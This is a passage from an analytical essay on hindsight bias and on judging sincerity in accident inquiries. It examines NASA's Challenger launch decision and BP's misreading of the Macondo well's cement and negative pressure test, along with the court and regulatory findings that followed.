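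Woods, Cook and Dekker wanted investigators to assume local rationality, the principle that an action should be explained by what made sense to the person at the time, given his goals, knowledge and focus of attention. For Mulloy at eleven o'clock on the night before the launch, this means starting from the safe flights, the erosion limit and the cold tests he trusted. Thiokol had also just withdrawn its objection, and it was understandable that he accepted its word.

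The principle is useful for explaining conduct, but it can't show whether someone was sincere, because lying also makes sense to the liar. The bridge inspector who signed a false certificate to win her firm a contract acted rationally, given her goals and what she knew. An investigator who looks for why a person's conduct made sense to them will find a reason in every case, and still has to ask whether the person believed what they told others.

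The commentator preferred to look for the conditions that shape people's choices rather than hunt for errors, but conceded that hindsight bias affects this method too, because an investigator can easily overestimate how noticeable a piece of information was.

### The missing chart

Nobody on the teleconference had a chart of O-ring damage against temperature for every flight. After the accident, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley drew one in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). It covered 23 of the 24 earlier flights, because the boosters from the other had sunk.

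Seven of the flights had come back with heat damage to the rings in their field joints. Plotted alone, the seven make a rough U, with three damaged rings at 53 °F, two at 75 °F, and one on each flight in between. Kilminster had written in his fax that the temperature data were "not conclusive" for predicting whether gas would get past a primary ring, which was a fair reading of those seven points. But adding the 16 undamaged flights shows that all four flights colder than 65 °F had damage, compared with only three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest would have been about 1 in 250.

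Dalal and colleagues then used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no results, to relate temperature to the probability of damage. From this they estimated that the risk of a joint failing catastrophically was at least 13 per cent at the launch temperature of 31 °F. Waiting until the joints were at 60 °F would have cut the risk to about 2 per cent, still some 2,000 times the 1 in 100,000 that NASA's managers quoted for the whole shuttle.

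The estimate for 31 °F goes far beyond the data, because the coldest earlier flight was at 53 °F. *Shuttle Challenger*, a student exercise at Berkeley based on the 1989 paper, shows how uncertain such an estimate is. At 36 °F the model predicted damage to about four of the six primary rings, with a margin of error from one ring to all six.

If the true risk was near 13 per cent, Challenger was likely to survive the cold. Had it survived, the managers would have made the same decision on the same evidence, and they could have cited the flight as another success at the next review.

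Edward Tufte, an authority on the display of data, blamed the engineers for not charting damage against temperature for all the flights. He thought that they had the right theory and were thinking causally, but that none of the 13 charts they sent to NASA showed this relationship. With the right chart, he wrote, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather". In *The Challenger*, Bruce Tognazzini agreed that Tufte's version of the chart would have saved the astronauts, and thought even a child could understand it.

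Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002), in *Representation and Misrepresentation*, replied that Tufte had judged the engineers by data they did not have. Boisjoly was defending his own conduct. According to the reply, the engineers knew the ring temperatures for only two flights, at 53 °F and 75 °F. In September 1985 Boisjoly had listed the information his team needed, including the air temperature at each launch, and he received none of it. This conflicts with the report by Dalal and colleagues that a plot of all seven damaged flights played an important part in the teleconference. Tufte's own count supports Boisjoly, since the charts lacked temperatures for 22 of the 24 flights (92 per cent).

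The engineers' test results also conflicted. Thiokol had fired four full-size motors on their sides with the rings at 47 to 50 °F, and every ring had held. Tufte dismissed these firings as barely relevant because the motors never left the ground. According to Robison and colleagues, the firings strained the joints more than a launch did. The plate tests, in which cold rubber was slow to spring back, suggested that cold rings might not hold, and nobody on the team could explain the conflict.

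They also objected that Tufte had scored damage in general, when the engineers specifically feared that a cold ring would not seal at all. This is a good point, since light grey soot on one flight and thick black grease on another meant very different things to Boisjoly. Their complaint that Tufte had mixed air temperatures with ring temperatures is weaker, because Dalal and colleagues had plotted calculated joint temperatures for 23 flights eight years before his book appeared.

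Tufte also knew to plot damage against temperature. In 1985 Thiokol's engineers suspected the putty, whose formula had changed, and the higher leak-check pressure. An engineer who plotted damage against everything he could measure might have found several patterns. The temperature pattern is still convincing, especially as there was a physical reason for it, but it would have looked less decisive among many other charts.

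Still, Tognazzini's question of why the engineers lacked the temperatures needs no hindsight. Robison and colleagues explained that working out the ring temperature for each flight took a detailed weather history, which wasn't worth doing for a variable nobody thought relevant. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of their account, in which Boisjoly had suspected cold since the flight of January 1985 and Thiokol had its plate results within a few months. Somebody should have answered Boisjoly's request that autumn, and that would be true even if Challenger had landed safely.

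### Which warnings an inquiry reads

Managers who say their critics are judging with hindsight have a good reply to claims that a danger was obvious, but a weaker one to documents written before the accident. Boisjoly warned of loss of life in July 1985, and Leon Ray called the joint's design unacceptable in 1977, so knowledge of the Challenger accident could not have influenced either judgement.

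But hindsight does affect which documents become famous. The Presidential Commission collected memos about O-rings because an O-ring had failed, and it had much less reason to look for equally urgent memos about parts that worked. If ice from the launch pad had destroyed the shuttle, engineering ethics lecturers would now teach Rockwell's warning about the ice, and few people would have heard of Boisjoly.

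Suppose that engineers had written 50 memos as worried as Boisjoly's, each about a different critical part, and that only one of those parts failed in 25 flights. A manager who discounted every memo would have been right 49 times, and one who acted on all of them would seldom have launched anything. If there had been only two or three such memos, ignoring one would look much worse. Investigators need to know roughly how many there were to judge the manager.

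Some evidence about the O-rings does not depend on the outcome, because people at NASA and Thiokol singled out the problem before the accident, with a launch constraint, a briefing at headquarters and a team to redesign the seals. The warning stood out at the time, although it was not certain to prove right.

Some criticisms would also still hold if Challenger had landed safely. Aldrich still would not have known about the launch constraint, and NASA's managers would still have questioned only the advice to wait. But the charge that they ignored an obvious danger would look much weaker, since it rests largely on knowing that the joint failed.

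### What an inquiry can do

Baron and Hershey remarked that governments don't usually appoint commissions to examine decisions that turned out well. An inquiry could correct for this by reviewing some such decisions. For the shuttle, it might have checked every launch from 1984 to 1986 to see which contractors had raised objections, who overruled them and on what evidence. The House committee did a little of this when it looked back at earlier countdowns in cold weather. Its findings helped the managers' case, but a fuller search could have hurt it, for example by showing that they normally halted a launch when a contractor objected.

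An inquiry can also hide the outcome from some of its assessors. They would receive the file as it stood at eleven o'clock on the night before launch, without names or dates, and decide whether to launch. Legal scholars have proposed something similar for negligence trials, in which jurors would judge the defendant's conduct before learning what it led to. But jurors can guess from the existence of a trial that something went wrong. An inquiry could avoid this problem by mixing in files from flights that landed safely. Most engineers would recognize Challenger even without names or dates, so the method is better suited to less well-known accidents.

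Assessors who must know the outcome can write down how else events might have gone. In the experiments that reduced the bias, people had to give reasons another result could have occurred or list facts that supported that result. Kamin and Rachlinski suggested verdict forms that would make jurors do this on paper, since asking them only to imagine alternatives had failed in the flood case. The Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019) advises its staff to consider what people knew at the time of a decision before giving feedback on it. This advice is sensible, but it is much like the instruction that did not help the jurors.

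The best protection against hindsight bias is for managers to record a probability for each serious risk when they sign a safety claim, so that investigators need not rely on what anyone remembers believing. NASA's managers signed for the joint without giving a probability. A figure Mulloy had written down on 27 January would have been better evidence of what he believed than his months of testimony, although a manager who expected investigators to read it might have been tempted to write a reassuring number.

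## 2009–2010: Why BP and the rig crew thought the Macondo well was sealed

BP's engineers never estimated how likely the cement in the Macondo well was to fail, but they wrote that they were pleased with it. At 5.45 a.m. on 20 April 2010, sixteen hours before the well blew out, Nathaniel Chaisson, an engineer on the Deepwater Horizon for the cement contractor Halliburton, emailed that his crew had finished the job "and it went well". Brian Morel, a BP drilling engineer who had watched the work, told his colleagues the same before he left the rig, and David Sims, BP's wells operations manager, replied, "Great job guys!"

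The emails come from the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. President Obama set up the commission, and Fred Bartlit, a trial lawyer, led its investigation.

### Injuries and blowouts

Before the Texas City explosion, BP's managers had taken a falling injury rate as a sign that the refinery was safe. An injury rate is just as poor a guide to the risk of a blowout. Twisted ankles and crushed fingers are common enough on rigs for managers to count them and see whether gloves or handrails have helped. Blowouts are rare, and they happen when oil or gas gets past the cement, the drilling fluid and the valves in turn. Even years without an injury would not show a crew whether the cement in its next well would hold.

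The Deepwater Horizon Study Group's *Final Report on the Investigation of the Macondo Well Blowout* (2011) accused BP of a "trip-and-fall compliance mentality". Mark Hafle, the senior drilling engineer on the well, told BP's investigators that he had no idea who was accountable for meeting the company's drilling safety standards. Sims told them it was more a case of "we are all accountable". Shared responsibility works well for personal safety, because anyone can shout when a load swings over someone's head, but nobody on the rig could see the cement more than three miles below.

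Near misses are better evidence of blowout risk, and Macondo had already had one. At about 13,250 feet, fluid from the rock had entered the well, which drillers call a kick. According to the National Academies, the crew closed a valve on the blowout preventer, but the drill pipe stuck, and they had to abandon the bottom of the hole and drill around it. The crew could have taken this as a warning about the well or as proof that they could handle a kick.

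### Cement with little room for error

To finish the well, BP had to cement a steel pipe, the casing, into the hole. Halliburton would pump cement down the inside of the casing and up the narrow gap around it, where it would harden and seal off the oil and gas. Until the cement hardened, the weight of the drilling mud, a dense fluid that filled the well, held the oil and gas back.

The mud had to be heavy enough to hold back the oil and gas without cracking the rock. On 9 April mud began leaking into the rock near the bottom of the well, and BP had to stop drilling short of its planned depth. The National Academies put the remaining margin at 0.2 pounds per gallon (ppg), for a mud that weighed about 14.1 ppg.

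BP's engineers thought the biggest danger was cracking the rock again and losing cement into it, and Bartlit's team accepted that they may have been right. They used less cement, pumped it slowly and had Halliburton foam it with nitrogen to make it lighter. They planned for the cement to reach 503 feet above the highest oil or gas. The regulator required 500 feet, and BP's own standard called for 1,000 unless the company checked the cement with sonic instruments.

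Each of these choices reduced the risk of losing cement but raised the risk of a poor seal. Bartlit's team found no sign that anyone at BP had considered the combined risk. It thought BP had treated each problem as "surmountable and then forgettable".

### Six centralizers

Centralizers hold the casing in the middle of the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it. If the casing lies against one side, the cement can leave a channel of mud there, and gas can later rise through that channel. BP's January plan called for at least 11 centralizers. At the end of March, Morel asked the supplier for between seven and ten. The supplier had only six in stock, and the team settled for those.

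On 15 April Jesse Gagliano, a Halliburton engineer who worked on the same floor as BP's team in Houston, put new measurements of the hole into a computer model of the cement job. The model predicted channels in the cement with six centralizers, fewer with ten and fewer still with 21. Gregg Walz, BP's engineering team leader, had 15 more centralizers flown to the rig by the next morning.

When the centralizers arrived, Morel saw that the collars meant to hold them in place were separate pieces. John Guide, who led BP's wells team, had recently had problems with that type and feared that a centralizer would slip and jam the casing partway down the hole. He also noted that fitting them would take ten hours. He decided not to use them, and Walz agreed and apologized for the "miss-step". Neither consulted the supplier's technician, who had flown out to supervise the installation.

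Brett Cocales, a BP operations engineer, then wrote to his colleague Morel, "who cares, it's done, end of story", and added that they would probably get a good cement job. He was predicting success, although the wording sounds callous. He also said he would rather have to squeeze in more cement later than get the casing stuck. The engineers seem to have thought that the worst result of using six centralizers would be an expensive repair. Gagliano, who had recommended 21, told congressional investigators that he had not expected a problem controlling the well either.

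On 18 April Gagliano ran the model again, and this time it predicted a "SEVERE" potential for gas flow. He sent BP the result at nine that night, after the crew had been lowering the casing for more than 17 hours. He discussed the risk of channels with Walz the next morning, and Walz spoke to Guide, but BP went ahead.

BP had some reason to doubt the result, because Gagliano had assumed seven evenly spaced centralizers and used the wrong reservoir pressure. But four days earlier the team had relied on the same model, with less complete data, to conclude that it could cement the well as designed. Like NASA's managers on the night before Challenger's launch, BP's engineers were much more critical of the answer they didn't want. The investigators could not determine whether the missing centralizers contributed to the blowout.

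### The foam tests

Foamed cement makes a good seal only if the nitrogen stays in small, separate bubbles while the cement sets. To test this, technicians whip air into a sample, let it harden in a cylinder and measure the density at the top and bottom. Both should be close to the design density, which at Macondo was 14.5 ppg. A higher figure means that gas has escaped or that the technicians never managed to make a proper foam. Halliburton's laboratory ran four such tests on versions of the Macondo cement:

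| Approximate date (2010) | Density at top (ppg) | Density at bottom (ppg) | Stable? | Did BP have the result before the blowout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February | 16.8 | 17.6 | No | No |
| 17 February | 15.9 | 15.9 | No | Yes |
| 13 April | 15.7 | 15.1 | No | No |
| 18 April | 15.0 | 15.0 | Arguable | No |

BP therefore had one failed result, which Gagliano sent in March and again on 1 April. The densities at the top and bottom matched, so a hurried reader might have mistaken it for a pass. One of BP's cement specialists had also warned Morel in March that foam could be unstable in a well drilled with oil-based mud, but the specialist saw no test results until after the blowout. On 17 April Morel told Gagliano that he preferred a recipe that would set more slowly, even "with the added risk of having issues with the nitrogen".

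The reports Gagliano had sent that day left out the failed test from earlier in the week. Only the last test arguably passed, and before it technicians had stirred the heated cement for three hours, longer than in any earlier test. Industry experts told the investigators that the longer stirring made a pass more likely. Halliburton said the laboratory had finished the test on the afternoon of 19 April, a few hours before pumping began, but the company didn't show that any engineer had looked at the result. Chevron later tested the same recipe nine times for the commission and could not produce a stable foam.

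Halliburton had results that BP needed, so concealment is a more serious possibility here than anywhere else in the preparations for the cement job. But the investigators could not tell whether the people responsible for the cement had missed the results or had seen them and thought them good enough. Halliburton refused to let the investigators question Gagliano again or interview his supervisors. The refusal is a reason to suspect that their answers would have hurt the company, but it does not show what Gagliano believed when he sent the reports.

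### The cancelled log

BP could have checked the cement by running a log, which means lowering sonic instruments into the well. It had brought a crew from the oilfield services company Schlumberger to the rig to do this, but its engineers had decided in advance to use the crew only if they lost fluid while pumping the cement. They lost none, so BP sent the crew home on a helicopter that left at about 11.15 a.m. on the day of the blowout. The log would have cost about $128,000 and taken about eight hours.

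Bartlit's team said most operators would not have run a log at this stage, but thought BP should have because this cement job was unusually risky. Getting all the fluid back meant that the cement had not leaked into the rock, but not that it had gone where it should or sealed the gap. Chaisson later explained that the job was "successful on the surface" and that he could not be sure it had sealed off the oil and gas. He and BP could both call the job a success in good faith, but he meant that the pumping had gone to plan, while BP's engineers took it to mean that they did not need the log.

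### Time and cost

The log was one of several steps that BP could skip to save time. Another was pumping mud all the way around the well before cementing, which helps to clean the hole and could have taken 12 hours. According to *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit* (2011), a summary from Bartlit's law firm, Bartlit Beck, BP also planned to have the Deepwater Horizon install a lockdown sleeve, which locks the casing to the wellhead, instead of leaving the work for later in the project. BP expected this to save 5.5 days and $2 million, but the well blew out before the crew reached that step.

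BP wanted to install the lockdown sleeve last, so it planned to replace more than 3,000 feet of heavy mud in the well with seawater before adding another barrier. That left the cement at the bottom as the only barrier in the well itself, although the crew could still close the blowout preventer on the seabed.

The savings do not prove that BP's engineers knowingly traded safety for money. They had technical reasons for several of the choices, since pumping more mud might have cracked the rock and the extra centralizers might have jammed. As precautions, they had also paid to fly in those centralizers and to keep the Schlumberger crew on the rig for more than a day, but they used neither, which saved time. An engineer who wanted to finish could easily have overestimated the strength of the technical arguments for doing less.

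The Deepwater Horizon Study Group conceded that there was perhaps no clear-cut evidence that anyone consciously put cost before safety. It argued that this "misses the point", because an organization's "unconscious mind" governs what its people do. This claim is hard to test, since almost any decision that saved money would fit it. There is better evidence for the group's claim that people had seen the trade-offs as safe, because the emails about the centralizers support it.

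The team was also somewhat disorganized. BP had reorganized its Gulf of Mexico drilling staff in early April, and it changed the procedure for closing up the well at least four times in the last nine days. On 17 April Guide complained to Sims that the men running the well for BP felt they were "flying by the seat of our pants". He warned, "The operation is not going to succeed if we continue in this manner."

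Guide's doubts were about last-minute changes, such as the order for extra centralizers, which he blamed on the "paranoia" of the engineering leaders. He would hardly have called their caution paranoia if he had privately expected the cement to fail.

### The negative pressure test

Other doubts were about the well itself. On 19 April the crew had trouble closing the valves at the bottom of the casing. They raised the pressure nine times before something gave way. Morel wrote, "still not sure what we blew yet", and Hafle wrote that the valves had shifted, "Or we hope so." Pumping mud then took less pressure than expected, and the team decided that the gauge was probably broken. Morel and others felt comfortable continuing because they were going to pressure-test the well later. BP has since argued that the low reading was normal and the prediction was wrong.

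Only a negative pressure test could check the cement at the bottom of the well. On the morning of 20 April, the well passed a positive pressure test, in which the crew pumps in fluid and watches for a drop in pressure, the sign of a leak. But a plug above the cement kept the pressure from reaching it. In a negative pressure test, the crew lowers the pressure inside the well to what it will be after the rig leaves, and watches for anything coming in. If the pressure rises from zero after the crew has released it, or fluid keeps flowing from an open pipe, the well is leaking.

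At Macondo, the crew had to pump seawater down the drill pipe to push the mud out of the top part of the well. Then they closed a rubber ring in the blowout preventer around the drill pipe to keep the mud above from pressing on the well below. They could measure the pressure under the ring through the drill pipe or through the kill line, a narrower pipe running down to the blowout preventer. Both readings should have been the same, and the investigators compared the two pipes to straws in one glass of water.

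BP made the test harder to interpret by its use of spacer, a fluid that crews pump between the seawater and the mud to keep them apart. BP used 454 barrels, more than twice the usual amount, and made the spacer from leftover material meant for plugging cracks in rock. This let BP dump the material at sea instead of shipping it ashore as hazardous waste. The mud contractor had warned that the material could congeal in narrow spaces.

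The crew closed the ring just before 5 p.m. and tried to release the pressure in the drill pipe, but could not get it below 260 pounds per square inch (psi). When they shut the pipe, the pressure rose to 1,262 psi. They then noticed that the fluid level above the ring was dropping; the ring was leaking. They tightened it and tried again. This time the pressure fell to zero, but about 15 barrels of fluid flowed out, when they should have expected three to five. After they shut the pipe, the pressure rose to at least 773 psi.

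The crew released the pressure a third time, through the kill line, and over about the next half hour the pressure in the drill pipe climbed to 1,400 psi. Later analysis showed that the reservoir would have produced roughly that pressure if there had been no cement at the bottom of the well.

Bob Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, the BP well site leaders, discussed the pressure reading with the Transocean drilling crew. According to the BP men present, Jason Anderson, who supervised the drilling crew, attributed it to a "bladder effect", in which the heavy mud above the rubber ring pushed down on it and passed pressure to the well below. Dewey Revette, the driller, said he had seen this before. Lee Lambert, a BP trainee, asked about it and accepted Anderson's answer, though he later agreed that it made no sense. Even if the mud had squeezed the well in this way, releasing the pressure would have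 removed the effect.

Vidrine asked for another test, on the kill line, partly because BP's permit specified it. The crew opened the line, saw the pressure fall to zero and observed no flow for 30 minutes. But the pressure in the drill pipe was still 1,400 psi. The National Academies suggested that spacer had plugged the kill line or balanced the pressure in it, or that someone had left a valve in the wrong position. By about eight o'clock the group had decided that the well had passed.

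### How the failed test became a pass

Nobody had worked out what pressures or volumes to expect. BP's instructions did not define a failed test, and the contractor's final procedure for replacing the mud covered the test only with the words "conduct negative test". Kaluza told BP's investigators, "We didn't talk about what if the negative test fails." Without a standard for comparison, the men could treat strange readings as something to explain.

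Their first explanation was partly right, since the ring had been leaking. Finding the leak gave them a good reason to distrust the early readings, and perhaps made it easier to believe that the later ones also had a harmless cause. In Starbuck and Milliken's terms, they noticed the signal but misinterpreted it.

The bladder effect theory probably did more harm than confidence in the cement. Suppose a well site leader was 95 per cent sure that the cement was sound, and thought that sound cement would give a 1,400 psi reading in only one test in 100, while failed cement would almost always give one. After seeing that reading, he should have been only about 16 per cent sure. But if he believed that a bladder effect would produce it in half of all tests on sound wells, he would still be about 90 per cent sure. Anderson's reported assurance, "Bob and Don, this happens all the time," made the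 reading seem common on sound wells. Kaluza later said that if Anderson had seen the effect so often, it must be real.

The group then tested the kill line and found no flow, as it expected. To interpret the test properly, the men had to explain why the other pipe showed pressure when the kill line had no flow. Instead, they accepted the kill line result and explained away the pressure. Bartlit's team concluded that the crew had "kept running tests and proposing explanations until they convinced themselves".

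Four months earlier, Transocean had nearly had the same accident in the North Sea. A well passed its negative test, but its barrier failed while the crew was replacing heavy fluid with seawater. They shut the well in time, and Transocean later said the passed test had "blinkered" the crew's sense of the risk. On 5 April, Transocean posted an online advisory warning crews not to be complacent after a well passed such a test, but the investigators found no sign that anyone on the Deepwater Horizon had read it.

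BP did not tell Transocean that Halliburton had recommended more centralizers, and BP's engineers did not stress to the men doing the test that the cement was unusually likely to fail. This gave the crew some excuse for expecting the test to go well, but they had much less excuse for dismissing the bad result.

### Whether they believed it

Anderson, Revette and the assistant driller Stephen Curtis took part in the discussion, and all three died that night. It's very hard to believe they thought gas was entering the well.

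The presence of executives on board is weaker evidence that BP thought the well was sealed. Sims and Pat O'Bryan, BP's vice president for drilling and completions, were touring the rig with Transocean managers during the test. They presumably thought the rig was safe to visit, but there is no sign that anyone asked them about the pressure. When the tour reached the drilling cabin, the Transocean executive Daun Winslow saw the crew was confused about something and asked two senior Transocean men on the rig to stay and help.

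Less than a week after the blowout, Kaluza wrote in an email to BP's managers, "I believe there is a bladder effect", and explained how it could have produced the pressure. He also described the test results as "rock solid". BP's engineers could see the flaw in the theory at once, and O'Bryan replied with several lines of question marks. Kaluza had reason to defend himself, but if he had been inventing an excuse, he would probably have chosen one that experienced drilling engineers might accept. The email is good evidence that he believed the theory after the accident, and fairly good evidence that he had believed it on the night of the blowout.

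It is less certain that the theory came from Anderson. BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* (2010) acknowledges that its investigators did not transcribe their interviews or ask the witnesses to check the notes. Kaluza and Vidrine declined to speak to later investigators, one citing medical grounds and the other his right not to incriminate himself. All three witnesses worked for BP and were describing what a dead Transocean employee had said, and Transocean disputed their accounts. But the accounts agreed with one another, and Bartlit's team found no evidence against them.

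Vidrine seems to have had the most doubt. He asked for the second test and kept talking about the 1,400 psi for so long that, he said, the crew found it "humorous". When Hafle called from Houston shortly before nine, Vidrine told him that there had been trouble with the test but they had resolved it. He may have mentioned the 1,400 psi. Hafle had the well's data on his screen, and Bartlit's team found no sign that anyone onshore discussed the test further.

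Sims, Guide, Walz and Cocales all said later that they would have insisted on more tests if the men on the rig had called. The investigators thought this self-serving but believable, because every expert they consulted rejected the bladder effect. Hafle's call is a reason for some doubt. He was one of the engineers ashore and heard about the trouble while there was still time to close the well, but he seems to have accepted that the trouble was over.

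The crew's behaviour in the last hour also suggests that they believed the well was sealed. They kept replacing mud with seawater and missed several signs that oil and gas were coming up the well. At 9.27 p.m., less than 15 minutes before the blowout began, they noticed an odd pressure reading and stopped pumping to investigate, but according to Bartlit Beck they "showed no hint of alarm".

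## 2010–2016: What inquiries and courts found about BP

Almost everyone who studied the pressure test after the blowout agreed that the men on the rig had misread it. They disagreed about how badly the men had behaved, partly because investigators, a judge and prosecutors had different purposes.

BP's investigators reported first, in September 2010. They wrote that the Transocean crew and BP's well site leaders had "reached the incorrect view" that the test had succeeded. This wording implies that the men were sincere, but the team had assumed this without testing it. BP explained that the team had not assessed anyone's intent or tried to determine which witnesses were credible.

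The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling put more of the blame on management. Its chief counsel's team concluded that BP "did not fully appreciate all of the risks" of the well, so BP could not have knowingly hidden the risks it missed. But BP's engineers did have reasons to doubt the cement. According to Bartlit Beck, they had worked around Halliburton's engineer for years and said he was "not cutting it", yet they did not review his work on Macondo carefully. They had also planned two negative pressure tests and then dropped one. An expert told the team that the men would have been less likely to misread the dropped test. Failing to check the work of an engineer they already distrusted looks worse than ordinary carelessness, though the team did not accuse anyone of avoiding bad news.

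### The call to Houston

BP's investigators also wrote that they had "found no evidence" that the men on the rig had consulted anyone outside their team about the strange pressure. But two months earlier, some of these investigators had interviewed Mark Hafle, the senior drilling engineer in Houston, about his telephone call with Donald Vidrine that evening. According to their notes, Vidrine told Hafle that there was pressure on the drill pipe but none on the kill line. Hafle replied that a test could not give that result if the crew had lined up the pipes properly, and suggested trapped pressure or a wrongly set valve. Vidrine said he had watched the kill line for 30 minutes without seeing a drip and was fully satisfied with the test.

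Judge Carl Barbier, who decided the civil claims, called BP's statement "patently false" in his September 2014 findings (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2014). Mark Bly, who had led BP's investigation, testified that his team left out the call because it came after the men had accepted the test. But the call ended at 9.02 p.m., and one of BP's own experts estimated that oil and gas passed the blowout preventer at about 9.38, so the crew still had about 36 minutes in which they could have closed the well. Barbier thought the investigators had recognized the call's importance and omitted it "to avoid casting further blame on BP".

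If he was right, BP's investigators concealed the best evidence that anyone ashore had heard about the pressure before the explosion. BP's report gave the impression that only people on the rig had made the mistake. Vidrine did speak to an engineer ashore and the work continued, but Bartlit Beck's press release likewise suggested that the blowout might never have happened if anyone had consulted one.

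The notes are more damaging to Hafle than to his colleagues. He told BP's investigators that the cement job's design was on the "ragged edge" and that he had expected a "shittie" result. If he thought so on 20 April, he had more reason than anyone to be alarmed by the pressure. Barbier found his failure to act "inexplicable". BP argued that Hafle had not known which of the evening's tests Vidrine meant, but Barbier answered that he could have asked, or looked at the well data on his computer.

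The notes are imperfect evidence, however. Hafle spoke 11 weeks after the accident, with his own lawyers and BP's present, and in his account he gave Vidrine good advice. With hindsight, he may also have remembered more doubt about the cement than he had felt. Neither he nor Vidrine testified at the trial.

### Reckless without knowing it

Barbier ruled that the spill resulted from BP's "gross negligence" and "willful misconduct". The legal meaning of willful misconduct is wider than the ordinary one, which suggests that someone knew the well was unsafe.

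The phrase mattered because the Clean Water Act allowed a penalty of up to $1,100 per barrel spilled, or nearly four times as much for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. BP argued that a grossly negligent person must be aware of the risk and indifferent to it. The government argued that an extreme departure from proper care was enough, whatever the person believed. Barbier agreed with the government. In case a higher court disagreed, he also considered whether BP's employees had been reckless, which both sides accepted as wilful misconduct.

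The legal definition of recklessness Barbier used covers a person who ignores a danger he understands, and also one who knows the relevant facts but does not realize how dangerous they are, although a reasonable person would. Barbier found that Vidrine knew facts that would have led a reasonable well site leader to stop, but did not find that he realized the well was leaking. Vidrine could therefore have been sincere and still have committed wilful misconduct.

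Vidrine later told investigators that the results had looked "squirrely" and that the pressure had concerned him. Barbier left open whether these statements reflected what Vidrine had thought at the time. If they did, Vidrine had a doubt, heard an engineer confirm it, and at 9.14 p.m. told the crew to restart the pumps after a pause for a different test, which looks like self-deception. If he only later came to remember having a doubt, he was simply wrong and too sure of himself.

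Barbier allowed for hindsight in judging the crew. Between 9.01 and 9.08 p.m. the drill pipe pressure rose by 100 psi when it should have fallen, and he accepted that a careful driller might have missed this. He was much stricter about the negative pressure test because the standard for passing it existed before the blowout. BP's instructions had not defined a failed test, but every expert agreed that people in the industry knew the pressure had to stay at zero once the crew had released it. Transocean's expert Calvin Barnhill said that a doubtful result counted as a failure ("the tie goes to the failed test").

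Barbier disagreed on some points with earlier investigators who had relied on BP's witnesses. He gave little weight to Vidrine's claim that the crew had found his worries about the pressure funny, because Lee Lambert, the BP trainee, and others testified that the crew had worked on the problem seriously. He also thought the "bladder effect" theory had more likely come from Robert Kaluza, the other well site leader, than from Jason Anderson, who died. Lambert testified that Anderson had offered the explanation first, but that Kaluza had told Lambert it was possible. In an email after the blowout, Kaluza explained the theory in more detail than Anderson reportedly had, and did not credit him with it. Barbier's inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since Kaluza had had five days to work out the details. If it is right, BP's witnesses wrongly blamed Anderson for the theory, though they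 may have misremembered.

Barbier also went further than the Deepwater Horizon Study Group on the role of money. He found that BP had made three decisions for profit: drilling the last 100 feet with little or no safety margin, cancelling the cement log and using leftover material as spacer. The National Academies had suggested several reasons why the kill line showed no pressure, and Barbier concluded that this spacer had probably clogged it. He found that BP's negligent acts, taken together, showed "a conscious disregard of known risks". This is his strongest finding about BP's state of mind, but an engineer can choose a cheaper option knowing that it adds some risk and still sincerely think it safe enough.

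The judge assigned 67 per cent of the fault to BP, 30 per cent to Transocean and 3 per cent to Halliburton. BP asked him to amend the findings or hold a new trial, but he refused that November, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2015).

### The manslaughter charges

Prosecutors had already brought criminal cases over the same test. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Agrees to Plead Guilty to Felony Manslaughter*, BP agreed in November 2012 to plead guilty to 14 counts, including 11 of felony manslaughter, and to pay $4 billion. BP admitted that its two well site leaders had negligently caused the deaths. It did not admit that they knew the well was leaking, and neither man was a party to the agreement.

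A grand jury charged Kaluza and Vidrine with 23 counts each: 11 of seaman's manslaughter, 11 of involuntary manslaughter and one of violating the Clean Water Act. The charges alleged negligence and gross negligence, so prosecutors did not have to show that either man had lied about the test.

A judge dismissed the seaman's manslaughter counts, and in March 2015 an appeals court agreed, because the men's work did not count as the "marine operations, maintenance and navigation" of a ship, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Former BP rig supervisor found not guilty in oil spill case*. The ruling was not based on what the men believed. The government dropped the involuntary manslaughter counts in December 2015. In its court filing, it said only that this was "in the interests of justice", according to Insurance Journal (2015), but a Justice Department spokesman said that it could no longer meet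 the legal standard, according to ABA Journal's *Federal jury finds engineer not guilty in BP oil spill case*. Testimony from the civil cases had helped to persuade prosecutors to drop the counts, according to McConnaughey and Kunzelman (2015), in *Manslaughter Charges Dropped In BP Oil Spill Case*.

Vidrine pleaded guilty to the remaining pollution charge, a misdemeanour. His plea agreement called for ten months' probation, 100 hours of community service and $50,000 in restitution, according to Insurance Journal's *Jury Clears BP Manager of Clean Water Act Charge* (2016). Kaluza went to trial, and a jury acquitted him in February 2016. According to Splash247, his lawyer argued that Kaluza had only been filling in, was off duty at the time and had deferred to the more experienced Vidrine.

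Fifteen months after Barbier found Vidrine reckless, prosecutors decided that they could not prove gross negligence against him. The two conclusions are compatible because Barbier needed only to find recklessness more likely than not, while a criminal jury would have had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt. Barbier was also deciding whether BP should pay more, not whether to send anyone to prison. Prosecutors did not charge Hafle, whom Barbier had also found reckless.

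### Five thousand barrels a day

Investigators could compare BP's statements about the size of the spill with figures in the company's files. On 29 April 2010, nine days after the blowout, BP told investors that the well was leaking up to 5,000 barrels of oil a day. It repeated the figure the next day and on 4 May attributed it to NOAA, the government's ocean and atmosphere agency.

According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2012), BP had at least five calculations, estimates or sets of data pointing to a much higher rate when it made the first two statements, and at least six by the third. One put the possible flow as high as 146,000 barrels a day. The SEC alleged that BP had no evidence that 5,000 barrels a day was either the maximum or the best estimate. BP's executives kept defending the number in May and called higher outside estimates scaremongering. In August a group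 of government and academic experts put the rate at 52,700 to 62,200 barrels a day. BP never corrected its filings, and in 2012 it agreed to pay $525 million to settle the case.

BP officials denied deliberately underestimating the spill, according to The Huffington Post's *Department Of Justice Investigates BP For Faulty Oil Spill Estimates* (2011). They said that measuring such a deep leak was very hard and that the government shared responsibility for the early figures. The estimate of 146,000 barrels might also have been a worst case that no engineer expected. That could explain why BP did not adopt the highest figure, but not why it didn't tell investors about any of the others.

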